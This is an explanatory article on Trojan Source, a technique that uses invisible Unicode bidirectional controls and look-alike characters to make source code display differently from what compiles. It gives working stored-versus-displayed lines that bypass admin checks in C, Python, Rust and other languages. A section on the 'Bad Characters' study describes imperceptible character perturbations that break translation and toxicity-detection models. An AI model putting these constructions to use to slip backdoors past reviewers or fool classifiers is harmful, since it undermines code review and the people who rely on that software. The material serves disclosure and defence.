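# Trojan Source: bidirectional-text attacks on source code and the industry response

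## How text is stored, displayed and compiled

Trojan Source is a class of attack in which source code, the text that programmers write, looks like one program on a screen but compiles into another. *Trojan Source*, a 2021 paper by Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson, showed how to do this with invisible formatting characters intended for languages such as Hebrew and Arabic. The attack exploits a mismatch between the rules for displaying text and the rules for compiling it, so it works even when the display software and the compiler (the program that turns source code into something a machine can run) both work as specified.

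### Characters as numbers

Computers store text as numbers. Nearly all software uses the numbers assigned by Unicode, a standard maintained by the Unicode Consortium that aims to cover every modern writing system and most historic ones. Each number is called a code point and is usually written as U+ followed by hexadecimal digits, so the letter a is U+0061. Unicode has room for 1,114,112 code points, and version 18.0 brought the number of characters to 172,808, according to Linuxiac's *Unicode 18.0 Released with 13,007 New Characters* (2026).

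Files consist of bytes, so an encoding has to turn code points into bytes and back. The most common encoding is UTF-8, which 97% of the ten million most visited websites used in 2021. According to *General Structure*, a chapter of the Unicode Consortium's standard, UTF-8 uses one byte for each of the first 128 code points. These are the ASCII set, which includes the English letters, the digits and the punctuation that programming languages use. Letters of many other alphabets take two bytes, code points from U+0800 to U+FFFF take three, and higher code points take four. The byte values of ASCII characters never occur inside a longer sequence, so a compiler that scans a file for a quotation mark cannot mistake part of a Hebrew letter for one. The formatting characters used in Trojan Source attacks each take three bytes. U+202E, for instance, is stored as E2 80 AE, which can be seen in a listing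 of the raw bytes, but the character has no visible form of its own on a screen.

Computers store text as numbers and display it as shapes. In an example from the Unicode Consortium's *The Unicode Standard*, when someone types a capital T, a word processor stores the number U+0054 in memory and also passes it to display software, which draws a shape on the screen. The shape, or glyph, comes from a font, and Unicode does not prescribe it. A compiler processes the numbers, while a person looking at the screen sees only the glyphs.

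### Logical order and visual order

A file stores its characters in logical order, which is roughly the order someone typed them in. Visual order is the order in which they appear on screen. The two match in English, but in a Hebrew word, the first letter in the file appears furthest to the right.

Hebrew and Arabic are written from right to left, but digits in both languages run from left to right, as do the English names and technical terms that often appear mid-sentence. Software therefore can't display these languages correctly by simply reversing each line. The Unicode Consortium's *Writing Direction and Bidirectional Text FAQ* uses the word bidirectional, or bidi, for text that runs both ways on the same line. The Unicode bidirectional algorithm is a set of rules for deriving visual order from logical order, and software that displays bidirectional text must follow it to conform to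 the standard.

The algorithm first splits the text into paragraphs and then treats each one separately. A paragraph here is usually whatever lies between two line breaks, so a single line of source code counts as one. Next comes the type of each character. In its specification of the algorithm the Unicode Consortium (2025) distinguishes three broad types:

- Letters are strong. A Latin letter always runs left to right, and a Hebrew or Arabic one right to left.
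- Digits are weak, and so are characters that commonly accompany numbers, such as the plus sign and the comma.
- Spaces and most other punctuation marks are neutral, with no direction of their own.

A neutral character takes the direction of the text around it. If the text on its two sides runs in different directions, it takes the direction of the passage that contains it, which at the outermost level is the direction of the paragraph. By default, the first strong character in the paragraph determines that direction, but a program can set it in advance, and a terminal may assume left to right.

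The specification writes its examples with capitals for right-to-left letters and lower case for left-to-right ones. The stored text `car is THE CAR in arabic` displays as `car is RAC EHT in arabic`. The space between THE and CAR has right-to-left letters on both sides, so it is reordered with them. Punctuation at a boundary between the two directions causes more difficulty. The stored text `he said "I NEED WATER!", and expired.` displays as `he said "RETAW DEEN I!", and expired.` The exclamation mark has a right-to-left letter before it and, after some more punctuation, a left-to-right letter after it. It therefore takes the paragraph's left-to-right direction and appears at the wrong end of the quotation, where someone reading from right to left would see it before the first word.

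Brackets need extra rules so that both members of a pair get the same direction and, in right-to-left text, each appears as its mirror image. U+0028 is always an opening parenthesis, but in right-to-left text it is displayed as `)`. Braces and the signs `<` and `>` behave the same way. This is harmless in prose, but Boucher and Anderson point out that in code it can reverse an inequality or a shift operator on the screen without changing the stored character. Arrows do not mirror, since an arrow may point at something else on the page.

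The algorithm reorders text by giving each character a level. Plain English text has level 0, Hebrew inside it has level 1, English inside that Hebrew has level 2, and so on. Text at even levels runs left to right, and text at odd levels runs right to left. The algorithm starts at the highest level on the line and reverses every unbroken run of characters at that level or above, then repeats this for each lower level down to 1. An English word inside a Hebrew phrase is therefore reversed twice, which leaves it readable.

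### Control characters and marks

Character types alone do not always produce the right display, as the misplaced exclamation mark shows. Unicode therefore includes nine invisible bidi control characters, which start or end a stretch of text with its own direction.

| Code point | Abbreviation and name | Effect | What closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| U+202A | LRE, left-to-right embedding | Treats the following text as embedded left-to-right text | PDF |
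| U+202B | RLE, right-to-left embedding | Treats the following text as embedded right-to-left text | PDF |
| U+202C | PDF, pop directional formatting | Closes the most recent open LRE, RLE, LRO or RLO | Needs no closing |
| U+202D | LRO, left-to-right override | Forces all following characters to run left to right | PDF |
| U+202E | RLO, right-to-left override | Forces all following characters to run right to left | PDF |
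| U+2066 | LRI, left-to-right isolate | Treats the following text as a separate left-to-right block | PDI |
| U+2067 | RLI, right-to-left isolate | Treats the following text as a separate right-to-left block | PDI |
| U+2068 | FSI, first strong isolate | Opens a separate block that takes its direction from its first strong character | PDI |
| U+2069 | PDI, pop directional isolate | Closes the most recent open LRI, RLI or FSI, along with any embedding or override still open inside it | Needs no closing |

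An embedding sets the direction of a passage, but the letters inside keep their own direction. An override also changes the direction of the letters, so a right-to-left override makes even Latin letters run from right to left. Legitimate uses are rare (one example in the specification is part numbers that mix English letters, digits and Hebrew), and the Unicode Consortium advises avoiding overrides wherever possible because of the security risk.

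Unicode 6.3 added isolates because embeddings can disturb the order of the text around them. Suppose an English sentence gives a Hebrew book title and then a price. If RLE and PDF enclose the title, the price is ordered with the Hebrew and moves to the other side of it: `it is called "$19.95 - "java OT NOITCUDORTNI NA in hardcover.` If RLI and PDI enclose the title instead, the price stays after it. Text inside an isolate does not affect the order of text outside it, or vice versa, and the whole isolate moves as one block when the surrounding text changes order.

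There are also two directional marks, the left-to-right mark (LRM, U+200E) and the right-to-left mark (RLM, U+200F). Each acts exactly like a letter of its direction, except that it does not display. A mark opens nothing and so needs no closing. One RLM after the exclamation mark in the sentence about water puts right-to-left characters on both sides of it, and the mark moves to the correct end of the quotation. (A third mark, U+061C, does the same work as an Arabic letter.)

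A line break closes any bidirectional embedding, override or isolate that is still open. The algorithm handles each paragraph separately, so a control character in a source file can disturb the display of only its own line.

### Two small examples

Boucher and Anderson introduce the control characters with the sequence RLI a b c PDI, which they say displays as `c b a`. This is correct if the three letters stand for characters with no left-to-right direction of their own, such as Hebrew letters. Under the specification, actual Latin letters display as `a b c`, because the isolate has level 1, the Latin letters inside it rise to level 2, and they are reversed twice. Displaying Latin letters as `c b a` requires an override, RLO a b c PDF, which makes all three count as right-to-left characters, so they stay at level 1 and are reversed once.

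Their other example works as they give it, and it matters more. It nests two left-to-right isolates inside a right-to-left one:

```
Stored:                      RLI  LRI a b c PDI  LRI d e f PDI  PDI
Letters after first pass:    c b a   f e d
Letters after second pass:   d e f   a b c
```

The six letters have level 2, and the inner control characters around them have level 1. The first pass reverses each group of letters in place. The second reverses everything inside the outer isolate, which swaps the two groups and restores the order of the letters within each, so the screen shows `d e f a b c`. The inner isolates keep the text within each group readable, while the outer one sets the order of the groups. Further layers allow finer rearrangements. Boucher and Anderson conclude that nesting allows almost any reordering, so the text on the screen can be an anagram of the text in the file.

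### What a compiler reads

A compiler goes through a file in logical order and groups the characters into lexical tokens, the units that the programming language recognises. In the line of C

```
price = 40; /* in euros */
```

it finds a name, an operator, a number and a semicolon. At `/*` a comment begins, a note for human readers, and the compiler discards everything up to `*/`. Strings work a little differently. A string is a piece of text that the program uses as data, such as a message to print, and it runs from one quotation mark to the next. Between them the language accepts almost any character, because the contents are not instructions.

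Compilers generally do not apply the bidirectional algorithm or otherwise process its control characters before they read the code. In most languages, a control character placed at random between tokens causes a syntax error. The compiler ignores the same character inside a comment and treats it as data inside a string. Comments and strings are therefore where a working program can contain these characters.

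The bidirectional algorithm has no rule about comments or strings, and it treats `*/` and the closing quotation mark as punctuation. If a bidi control character is still open when a comment ends (an unterminated control), it also affects the code that follows, up to the end of the line, and the display can mix words from the comment with words from the code. The 2021 attack exploits this. Hebrew or Arabic letters can also rearrange a line of code without any control character. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Source Code Handling* (2024) explains that this happens because code has a strong logical structure that a display meant for ordinary text may not reflect.

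### Look-alikes, invisible characters and code review

Text can also mislead readers without being reordered. A homoglyph is a character that looks the same as another but has a different code point. The Latin o, the Cyrillic o and the Greek omicron look identical in most fonts. Unicode gives them separate code points because they belong to different scripts and because many older encodings already distinguished them.

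In code, the difference can change what a program does. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a C function that appears to fill a rectangular table with zeros. Its outer loop counts with the Latin letter i, and its inner loop counts with a Cyrillic letter that looks identical. The instruction inside both loops uses the Latin i to choose the column, so the column never changes as the inner loop runs, and the function clears only the diagonal. The compiler treats the two letters as different names and reports nothing. Unicode's broader term for such characters is *confusable*, and the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) specifies ways to detect them, including a check for names that mix scripts.

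Some characters, such as the zero-width space (U+200B), are invisible when displayed. If one of two `user` strings contains a zero-width space, the strings look the same but a comparison between them fails. Bidi control characters and directional marks are also invisible, but they can change the display order of the visible text around them.

The usual safeguard against a harmful change is code review, in which another programmer reads a proposed change before it becomes part of the shared code. Reviewers look for ordinary mistakes and for deliberate flaws, such as a missing permission check or an early exit that skips a payment. Open-source projects depend heavily on review because they accept contributions from people the maintainers may never have met. Boucher and Anderson write that an attacker can plant a vulnerability in software that others rely on by corrupting an insider or by contributing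 a subtle flaw to an open-source project. They consider at least one review of every contribution essential to defend against both.

A reviewer normally reads the displayed text, while the compiler translates the stored text. Researchers have worked since the 1960s on proofs that a compiler's output correctly implements the source code it receives. Those proofs cover the step from the stored text to the running program, but not how the stored text is displayed on the reviewer's screen.

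## Misleading text direction and look-alike characters before the 2021 disclosure

Underhanded code is source code that looks to a reviewer as if it does one thing but does another. A message on a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2021) traces the idea to the Obfuscated V Contest, which Daniel Horn created in 2004. The older tricks need only ASCII characters: a letter l in place of the digit 1, misleading indentation, or a single `=`, which assigns a value, where the program needs `==`, which compares two values. Someone once tried to use that last change to insert a backdoor into an operating system kernel, but experienced developers noticed it. Boucher and Anderson accept that Trojan Source could also count as underhanded code. People had already misused the Unicode characters it relies on, mostly outside source code.

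### File names that display backwards

In August 2011 spammers sent out a program that installed the Bredolab malware and looked like a Word document. The disguise was a single right-to-left override (U+202E) in the file name:

```
Stored:     CORP_INVOICE_08.14.2011_Pr.phyl<RLO>cod.exe
Displayed:  CORP_INVOICE_08.14.2011_Pr.phylexe.doc
```

The override makes the seven characters after it run from right to left, so `cod.exe` appears as `exe.doc`. Windows runs the file as a program because the stored name still ends in `.exe`. The stored form `cod.exe` comes from internot-security's *How can I ever trust a filename again?!* (2011). Krebs on Security (2011), the site of the journalist Brian Krebs, gives it as `doc.exe`, which would display as `exe.cod`.

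The blogger at internot-security found the example unconvincing because the letters exe still appear just before the dot. Other extensions are harder to spot. MITRE's *Masquerading*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, describes a script stored as `photo_high_re<RLO>gnp.js`, which displays as `photo_high_resj.png`.

The security company Commtouch, later Cyren, had already reported the trick in 2010. The spammers put the files in zip archives, which many mail programs could not reliably scan. In *edocinU edirrevO tfeL ot thgiR gnisU erawlaM*, a post on the blog of the security company F-Secure, Sean (2011) noted that Windows still showed the `.exe` extension while the file was inside the archive. The file looked like a document only after the user had extracted it.

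Krebs also tried to attach a renamed program to a Gmail message. Gmail blocked it, but part of the warning came out backwards because the override in the file name was never closed and also affected the text Gmail had placed after the name. An unterminated control in a comment disturbs the code after it in the same way. A reader commented under the article that Microsoft had received a report of the file-name trick more than a year earlier and had replied that the feature was working as intended.

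### Look-alike names

Attackers have used homoglyphs, or look-alike characters, for longer than they have used misleading text direction. In July 2000 a scammer registered paypaI.com, with a capital I in place of the final l, to collect passwords for paypal.com. Unicode made such imitations much easier, because a Cyrillic а can replace a Latin a.

Web browsers partly protect users from look-alike web addresses by using Punycode, a standard for writing internationalised domain names in ASCII. Punycode turns a paypal.com with two Cyrillic letters into `xn--pypl-53dc.com`, and most browsers show that form in the address bar when a name looks suspicious. The protection covers only web addresses, and it depends on the browser's rules for when to show the Punycode form, because the conversion does not detect look-alikes.

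Jakob Lell (2014), in *Invisible configuration file backdooring with Unicode homoglyphs*, applied the same deception to a file that controls logins on Linux. Two of its lines matter here:

```
auth    [success=1 default=ignore]    pam_unix.so nullok_secure
auth    requisite                     pam_deny.so
```

The first line checks the password. If the password is right, `success=1` makes the system skip the next line. If it is wrong, the system goes on to `pam_deny.so`, which refuses the login. Lell took `pam_permit.so`, a module that approves every login, and copied it to a file whose name looks like `pam_deny.so` but has the Armenian letter U+0578 in place of the n. He then made the same substitution in the configuration file. From then on, the system accepted wrong passwords.

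The file has only five lines apart from comments, yet an administrator who had memorized all five could still miss the change. But the attacker needs administrator rights to make the change, so they would use the trick to keep access to a machine rather than to gain it.

### Swapped arguments in smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold and pay out money. People may read its source code before they pay into it, which gives a dishonest author a reason to mislead them. SWC Registry's *Right-To-Left-Override control character (U+202E)*, an entry in a list of smart-contract weaknesses, contains an example by Shahar Zini in Solidity, a language for contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. It is a game in which a player pays one ether, Ethereum's currency, to guess a secret number no higher than 10. The function that pays the winner expects the prize `p` first and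 the guess `n` second. The game calls it like this:

```
Stored:     checkAndTransferPrize(/*The prize<RLO>/*rebmun desseug*/n , p/*
Displayed:  checkAndTransferPrize(/*The prize*/p , n/*guessed number*/
```

The stored comment runs from the first `/*` to the `*/` before `n`, so the compiler passes `n` first and `p` second. A reader sees them in the expected order because the override inside the comment stays open and reverses the display of the rest of the line. With the arguments swapped, the function compares the secret number with the contract's whole balance instead of the player's guess. Solidity counts balances in wei (10^18 to one ether), so after the player's payment the balance is far above 10 and no guess can win.

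Researchers working with the company XM Cyber demonstrated a trick of this kind at the 2019 RSA security conference. They then added a check for it to Slither, a tool that scans Solidity code for flaws, according to Packet Storm's *Ethereum Smart Contracts Exploitation Using Right To Left Override Character*.

The Solidity compiler also gained a defence, which Contract Cops' *Right-To-Left-Override control character (U+202E)* dates to version 0.7.6. Boucher and Anderson tested twelve languages, and only Solidity's compiler had any protection against bidi control characters before their disclosure. It rejected overrides and embeddings but accepted isolates. Nested isolates are enough to change the order of words on a line, so Boucher and Anderson wrote a working attack that the compiler let through.

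### Earlier reports in programming languages

The clearest forerunner of Trojan Source in a general-purpose language is a report about Go, a language from Google. On 2 May 2017 a developer with the GitHub name karalabe (2017) opened issue 20209 in the Go project with this line:

```
Stored:     str, mask := "Hello, World!<RLO>10x<LRO>", 0
Displayed:  str, mask := "Hello, World!", 0x01
```

The line sets two variables, a string and a number. The right-to-left override puts `10x` at level 1, and the left-to-right override puts `", 0` at level 2. The bidirectional algorithm first reverses the level 2 text, then reverses everything after the first override, including that text. As a result, `", 0` appears in its normal order before a reversed `10x`. A reviewer sees a mask of 1, while the compiler sets it to 0 and treats `10x` as part of the string. karalabe pointed out that a mask may control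 file permissions, where one wrong bit matters.

The proposed remedy was to require programmers to write these characters in strings as visible escape sequences, such as `\u202E`. Brad Fitzpatrick of the Go team noted that Go already required escaping for a double quotation mark inside a string. Opponents replied that the change would break Go's promise to keep old programs working, and that an attacker had many other ways to hide bad code. Rob Pike, one of the language's designers, thought the language specification was the wrong place for a fix and could become a mess if it tried to cover every exploitable character. Two days later he suggested that either the language or `go vet`, Go's lint tool, might forbid all unescaped non-printing characters above U+007E.

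Others wanted code review tools to make the characters visible. karalabe answered that most Go projects did their reviews on GitHub, and that GitHub had said it did not care about such attacks.

Nigel Tao then showed that a ban on control characters would not be enough. In the following line, S stands for the Arabic letter seen (U+0633):

```
Stored:     const s = "S123S" //456
Displayed:  const s = "456// "S123S
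```

The line contains no invisible characters. The algorithm orders the punctuation and digits that follow the Arabic letters from right to left as well, so the comment appears to be inside the string.

Russ Cox, who also worked on Go, favoured an experiment in `go vet` and twice asked for a list of what it should check. In October 2017 he put the proposal on hold until someone supplied that list. The only later contribution before the 2021 disclosure came in August 2020, when someone suggested including three more code points.

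Russ Cox (2021), in *On “Trojan Source” Attacks*, cites the Go report and later examples in Rust (2018), C++ (2019) and Ruby (2020) to argue that the attack was old, as part of a wider case against fixing it in compilers. Other programmers reacted the same way. On the day of the disclosure, Jan Engelhardt wrote "Not so novel" on the oss-sec mailing list, and Jakub Jelinek, a GCC compiler developer, pointed to the Go issue in a comment on Polacek's *Implement warning for Unicode bidi override characters* (2021).

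The Unicode Consortium had also given some warning through a security report that discussed deceptive domain names at length and through published lists of confusable characters. In an interview for The CyberWire's *Using bidirectionality override characters to obscure code* (2021), Anderson said the designers of the bidi control characters had included "a very quiet warning" about misuse, which nobody followed up.

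Boucher and Anderson called Trojan Source a new type of attack, which overstates the novelty of its basic mechanism. The earlier Go example already had all the essential parts: control characters inside a string, a line that looks like valid code, and a different value in the compiled program. The smart-contract example does the same with a comment. But Perry Metzger (2021), in *Re: Trojan Source Attacks*, asked in reply to Engelhardt why so many compilers were affected if everyone already knew. The earlier reports had each dealt with one language, and outside Solidity they had led to no protection in any compiler that Boucher and Anderson tested. The record supports the more modest claim Boucher made to The CyberWire, that their contribution was a systematic overview with some new techniques. Anderson added that they had set out to get the industry to fix the problem.

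### "Bad Characters"

Trojan Source grew out of work on language-processing models, the kind of software that translates text or filters abusive comments. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, looked for inputs that make such models fail but look normal to a person. Earlier attacks on these models had used misspellings or odd paraphrases, which people could notice. The new ones changed the stored text in four ways:

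- **Invisible characters**, such as the zero-width space, can break a word into pieces that the model does not recognise.
- **Homoglyphs** replace familiar letters with rarer ones. When the word paypal contained a Cyrillic а, Google Translate turned it into the Russian word for father.
- **Reorderings** use bidi control characters. `Send money to account <RLO>4321` displays with the account number 1234, but a model that translated it into French wrote 4321.
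- **Deletions** add a character and then a backspace. The display shows neither, but the model receives both. These are harder to use in practice, because most systems do not copy deleted text to the clipboard.

The attack needed only the model's output. A search program began with 32 random sets of changes to a sentence, then combined and altered them for up to ten rounds, keeping whichever did the most damage. Boucher and colleagues allowed zero to five changes per sentence. They tested five open-source models from Facebook, IBM and Hugging Face, and three commercial services: Google Translate, Microsoft's translation service and Google's Perspective, which detects abusive comments. One change was often enough to reduce performance significantly, and three made most of the models useless.

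In some tests the attacker tried to force a particular wrong answer. The table gives the highest success rates with five changes.

| Task | Model | Sentences | Possible answers to force | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | RoBERTa (Facebook) | 100 | 3 | 80.0% |
| Finding names in text | BERT (Hugging Face) | 500 | 4 | 90.2% |
| Identifying an emotion | DistilBERT (Hugging Face) | 500 | 6 | 79.2% |

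The baseline for the first figure is about 33%, because one of the three answers was correct to begin with. The second uses a generous measure of success, which includes any attack where at least part of the output received the chosen label.

Homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions cut the performance of IBM's detector of abusive comments by up to 75%. Invisible characters had no effect on it or on the two Hugging Face models, probably because the software discarded them or the training data included them. Tests of the commercial translators used only 20 sentences each because of the cost.

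The most general defence converted the text to an image and read it back with character-recognition software, so that the model received the text a person would see. This stopped every invisible-character, reordering and deletion attack on the Facebook translation model, and most homoglyph attacks, but lowered the model's normal translation score by 6.2%.

Parts of this work had precedents too. Spammers had used zero-width characters to get past filters by 2018, and *Fall of Giants* (2021) had tested them against commercial text-analysis services two months before *Bad Characters*. Reordering carried over most directly to source code. *Bad Characters* included a method that nests bidi control characters to produce 2^(n−1) different stored orders for a string of n characters, or 512 for a ten-character string, all of which look the same on screen. Boucher told The CyberWire that after the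 paper came out, the researchers asked what other software they could mislead this way and soon settled on compilers and interpreters.

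## The 2021 attack and the languages it affected

The earlier examples in Go and Solidity each misled readers of a single language. Boucher and Anderson turned the trick into a method that works in most languages, and a public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2021-42574. The stored file must compile, so the attacker puts bidi control characters only in comments and strings. The attacker must also find an order in which the displayed line is valid code, which Boucher and Anderson call their key insight. A reviewer would probably notice the nonsense produced by a random reordering.

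The file then contains a harmful program, while the screen shows a harmless one made of the same visible characters (apart from brackets, which may appear as their mirror images). The method needs a text standard that can change the display order, but not necessarily Unicode. Boucher and Anderson repeated their experiments with the Chinese standard GB18030 and the Israeli standard SI1311:2002 and got the same results.

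### How the code gets into a project

The attacker wants to add harmful logic to a particular piece of software and needs a way to get text into its source code. Boucher and Anderson consider three:

- **A direct change.** Many open-source projects let anyone submit a pull request, a proposed change that the maintainers review and then accept or reject.
- **A change to an upstream dependency**, meaning other software that the target uses. The target inherits the flaw when its developers next update that software.
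- **A code sample on a public website**, which a developer copies into the target.

The attack can spread through copied code because bidi control characters survive copy and paste in most modern browsers, editors and operating systems. A developer sees the harmless version before and after pasting it, and the reviewer then receives the change from a trusted colleague. Boucher and Anderson cite research showing that many developers copy insecure code from sites such as Stack Overflow.

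For the attack to work, the compiler must also accept the control characters, and the reviewer's software must apply the bidirectional algorithm, as many editors and the three code hosts in Boucher and Anderson's tests did. The harmful program must also pass any tests the project runs. The C example below would fail any test that ran it as an ordinary user, so a real attacker would need a flaw that the tests do not cover.

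### Commenting out a check

In what Boucher and Anderson call a commenting-out attack, text that looks like code is really inside a comment and never runs. Their main example is a short C program that starts by setting a variable, `isAdmin`, to false. On the screen, the next line tests that variable, and the instruction below it, which prints "You are an admin.", appears to run only if the test succeeds. The program should therefore print nothing, but when someone compiles and runs it, the message appears. The line with the test explains why:

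```
Stored:     /*<RLO> } <LRI>if (isAdmin)<PDI> <LRI> begin admins only */
Displayed:  /* begin admins only */ if (isAdmin) {
```

In the stored line, the first two characters open a comment and the last two close it, so the compiler discards everything in between, including the `if`.

Red Hat, a company that develops Linux software, published a listing of every character in this line with its code point and bytes. The line has four control characters. The isolate around `if (isAdmin)` closes normally, but the override at the start and the isolate before `begin` stay open until the line break. These controls divide the line into blocks at different levels:

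| Stored text, in order | Level | Position on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| `/*` | 0 | Far left |
| `}` with a space on each side | 1 | Far right |
| `if (isAdmin)` | 2 | Just left of the brace |
| A single space | 1 | Just left of `if` |
| `begin admins only */` with a space before it | 2 | Directly after the opening `/*` |

The bidirectional algorithm leaves the opening `/*` where it is. It reverses each block at level 2, then reverses everything at level 1 or above as one stretch:

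```
After the opening /*:   } if (isAdmin)  begin admins only */
After the first pass:   } )nimdAsi( fi /* ylno snimda nigeb
After the second pass:  begin admins only */ if (isAdmin) }
After mirroring:        begin admins only */ if (isAdmin) {
```

The second pass reverses the order of the blocks and makes the words readable again. From right to left, the screen therefore shows the brace, the `if`, a space and the comment text, in the order the file stores them.

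The brace still faces the wrong way at that point. Under the Unicode Consortium's (2026) rules, software mirrors a bracket only if its final direction is right-to-left. The brace is at level 1, which is right-to-left, so an attacker who wants the reviewer to see `{` has to store `}`. The parentheses around `isAdmin` are at level 2, which is left-to-right, so they keep their shape.

The reviewer would also expect a closing brace further down. The line after the message supplies it in the same way:

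```
Stored:     /* end admins only <RLO> { <LRI>*/
Displayed:  /* end admins only */ }
```

Both stored braces are inside comments, so the compiler ignores them. It reads a program that sets `isAdmin` to false, prints the message and ends.

The same construction works for many other lines. After the override, blocks appear on screen in the reverse of their stored order, so the attacker can write the line that the reviewer should see, cut it into blocks and store them in reverse, with a left-to-right isolate around each block that has to stay readable. The line break closes the last isolate, so no closing character is needed after `*/`, where it would be outside the comment and a C compiler would reject it.

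The C line does not strictly need an override. Only a brace, some spaces and the isolates are directly under it, and none of these has a left-to-right direction to override. A right-to-left isolate (RLI) produces the same display. Boucher and Anderson used that substitution to get past the Solidity compiler's partial defence:

```
Stored:     /*<RLI> } <LRI>if (num > 0)<PDI> <LRI> positive numbers only */
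Displayed:  /* positive numbers only */ if (num > 0) {
```

The contract appears to add only positive numbers to a running total, but it also accepts negative ones. In the listing in Boucher's doctoral thesis, *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (2024), the disguise has a small flaw because the displayed code has one extra opening brace.

Python has no comments that open and close on the same line. A `#` starts a comment that runs to the end of the line. Boucher and Anderson's Python version therefore starts inside a string, in a program where `access_level` is `"user"`:

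```
Stored:     if access_level != 'none<RLO><LRI>': # Check if admin <PDI><LRI>' and access_level != 'user
Displayed:  if access_level != 'none' and access_level != 'user': # Check if admin
```

On the screen, the condition rules out anyone whose level is `none` or `user`. In the file, the check for `user` comes after the `#`, so it has no effect. The remaining check compares `user` with a string that contains `none` and two invisible characters. These strings don't match, so the program treats an ordinary user as an administrator.

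### Returning early

An early-return attack does the opposite: code that looks like part of a comment or string actually runs. The example is a Python program that takes 50 out of Alice's bank account, which holds 100. In simplified form, the function that does this looks like this on the screen:

```
def subtract_funds(account, amount):
    ''' Subtract funds from bank account then return; '''
    bank[account] -= amount
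```

The text between the triple quotation marks is a docstring, a string at the start of a function that describes what the function does. The line below it subtracts the amount, so the balance should fall to 50. It stays at 100 because of the docstring line:

```
Stored:     ''' Subtract funds from bank account then <RLI>''' ;return
Displayed:  ''' Subtract funds from bank account then return; '''
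```

In the file, the docstring ends at the second set of quotation marks. A semicolon in Python separates statements on one line, so `return` runs as a statement and ends the function before the subtraction. On screen, the right-to-left isolate moves `return` to the left of the semicolon and the quotation marks, where it looks like the last word of the docstring. The word stays readable because the bidirectional algorithm reverses its letters twice.

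The trick suits Python because three quotation marks look the same in either direction. The C comment ending `*/` becomes `/*` when reversed, and the displayed comment then has no end. The attacker cannot protect it with an isolate of its own, because the character that closes the isolate would again be outside the comment. Boucher and Anderson's workaround is an ending that reads the same both ways:

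```
Stored:     /* Say hello; newline<RLI> /*/ return 0 ;
Displayed:  /* Say hello; newline; return 0 /*/
```

A C compiler accepts `/*/` as the end of a comment because its last two characters are `*/`. The program ends before its next statement can print "Hello world." Programmers rarely write `/*/`, and Boucher and Anderson acknowledge that this unusual ending and the semicolon are visual clues to the attack.

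In SQL, a language for querying databases, the reversal helps the attacker. SQLite, the database software in the test, does not require a comment to have an end:

```
Stored:     /* Populate admins <RLO>/*
Displayed:  /* Populate admins */
```

The comment never closes, so the lines below this one are all part of it. They appear to add two administrators to a table, but the database adds neither.

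### Stretching a string

In a stretched-string attack, a string contains text that appears to come after it. The Rust Security Response WG's *Security advisory for rustc (CVE-2021-42574)* (2021), from the working group that handles vulnerabilities in the Rust language, uses this example:

```
Stored:     if access_level != "user<RLO> <LRI>// Check if admin<PDI> <LRI>" {
Displayed:  if access_level != "user" { // Check if admin
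```

The construction is the same as in the C example. Two isolates follow the override, one containing the apparent comment and the other the closing quotation mark and brace, and the display swaps them. A reviewer sees a comparison with `user` followed by a comment, but the compiler compares `access_level` with a longer string that includes `// Check if admin`. No user has that access level, so the two always differ, and an ordinary user passes a check meant to exclude them. Boucher and Anderson's JavaScript version differs only in its parentheses and variable name.

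A single zero-width space or homoglyph inside `"user"` would also make the comparison fail, and a check that looks only for bidi control characters would miss both. The Unicode Consortium recommends that software ignore directional formatting characters when it compares text. In a language that followed this advice, hidden control characters alone would not make the strings unequal, but the stretched string would still differ because it also contains the letters of the apparent comment.

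The technique also extends beyond ordinary strings. JavaScript allows search patterns between slashes, and Ruby accepts bidi control characters in the names of variables, so an attacker could stretch either of these. Boucher's assembly example (assembly is a readable form of a processor's own instructions) moves text the other way:

```
Stored:     .asciz "<RLO>"# <LRI>Hello world<PDI> #
Displayed:  .asciz "# Hello world #"
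```

The line appears to define a greeting, but the stored string contains only the override. The greeting is in a comment that starts at the first `#`.

### Results in twelve languages

The first successful tests in 2021 included C, C++, C#, JavaScript, Java, Rust, Go and Python. The paper's 2023 version also covers SQL, Bash, assembly and Solidity. Boucher and Anderson found all twelve languages vulnerable and rated how natural each technique looked. In this table, "clean" means that the displayed code follows the language's usual style, and "unusual style" means that it is valid but contains something odd, such as `/*/`.

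| Languages | Early return | Commenting-out | Stretched string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, SQL | Clean | Clean | Clean |
| C, C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, Rust, Go, Bash | Unusual style | Clean | Clean |
| Assembly, Solidity | Clean | Clean | Unusual style |

The rating for early returns in Solidity looks too favourable, because Boucher's listing for it also ends in `/*/`. The Bash tests used zsh, a different program that runs much the same scripts. The C and C++ tests covered both the GNU Compiler Collection (GCC) and Apple's version of the clang compiler.

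The paper states that each proof of concept appears to print nothing but prints "You are an admin." That is true of the main examples in nine languages. Boucher's listings also include programs with other effects:

| Proof of concept | What the displayed code should do | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Main examples in C, C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, Rust, Go, Python and Bash | Print nothing | Prints that the user is an admin |
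| C, early return | Print "Hello world." | Prints nothing |
| Python, early return | Reduce a balance from 100 to 50 | Leaves it at 100 |
| Bash, early return | Print a message | Exits first |
| SQL, commenting-out | Add Alice and Bob as administrators | Adds only Alice |
| SQL, early return | Add Alice and Bob as administrators | Adds nobody |
| Assembly, commenting-out | Print "Hello world" | Prints nothing |
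| Solidity, commenting-out | Add only positive numbers to a total | Adds negative numbers too |

These very small programs show that the compilers accept the technique. Boucher and Anderson did not test whether reviewers of a large project would miss it, and they launched no attacks on code they did not own. The central result is easy to check. In their instructions for repeating the work, they estimate that opening, compiling and running the C examples takes about ten minutes.

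Some attacks leave other traces. Commenting out the only line that uses a variable makes the Rust compiler warn that the variable is unused, though an attacker can easily avoid this by using the variable elsewhere. Go treats an unused variable as an error, and Boucher's Go example includes an extra line that uses `isAdmin` harmlessly. In an editor, comments and code may appear in the wrong colours, or the cursor may jump when someone moves through the line with the arrow keys. Boucher and Anderson expected most developers to overlook such signs.

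C# unexpectedly accepts bidi control characters anywhere in a name. It ignores these and other invisible formatting characters when it compares names, so a variable is the same with or without them. The programmer Jon Skeet explained this rule in a blog post (Skeet, 2014), and IntelliFactory's *When is an identifier not an identifier* (2014) reproduced the post's opening. Skeet also reported that the compiler of Mono, another implementation of C#, rejected such characters, and filed this as a bug.

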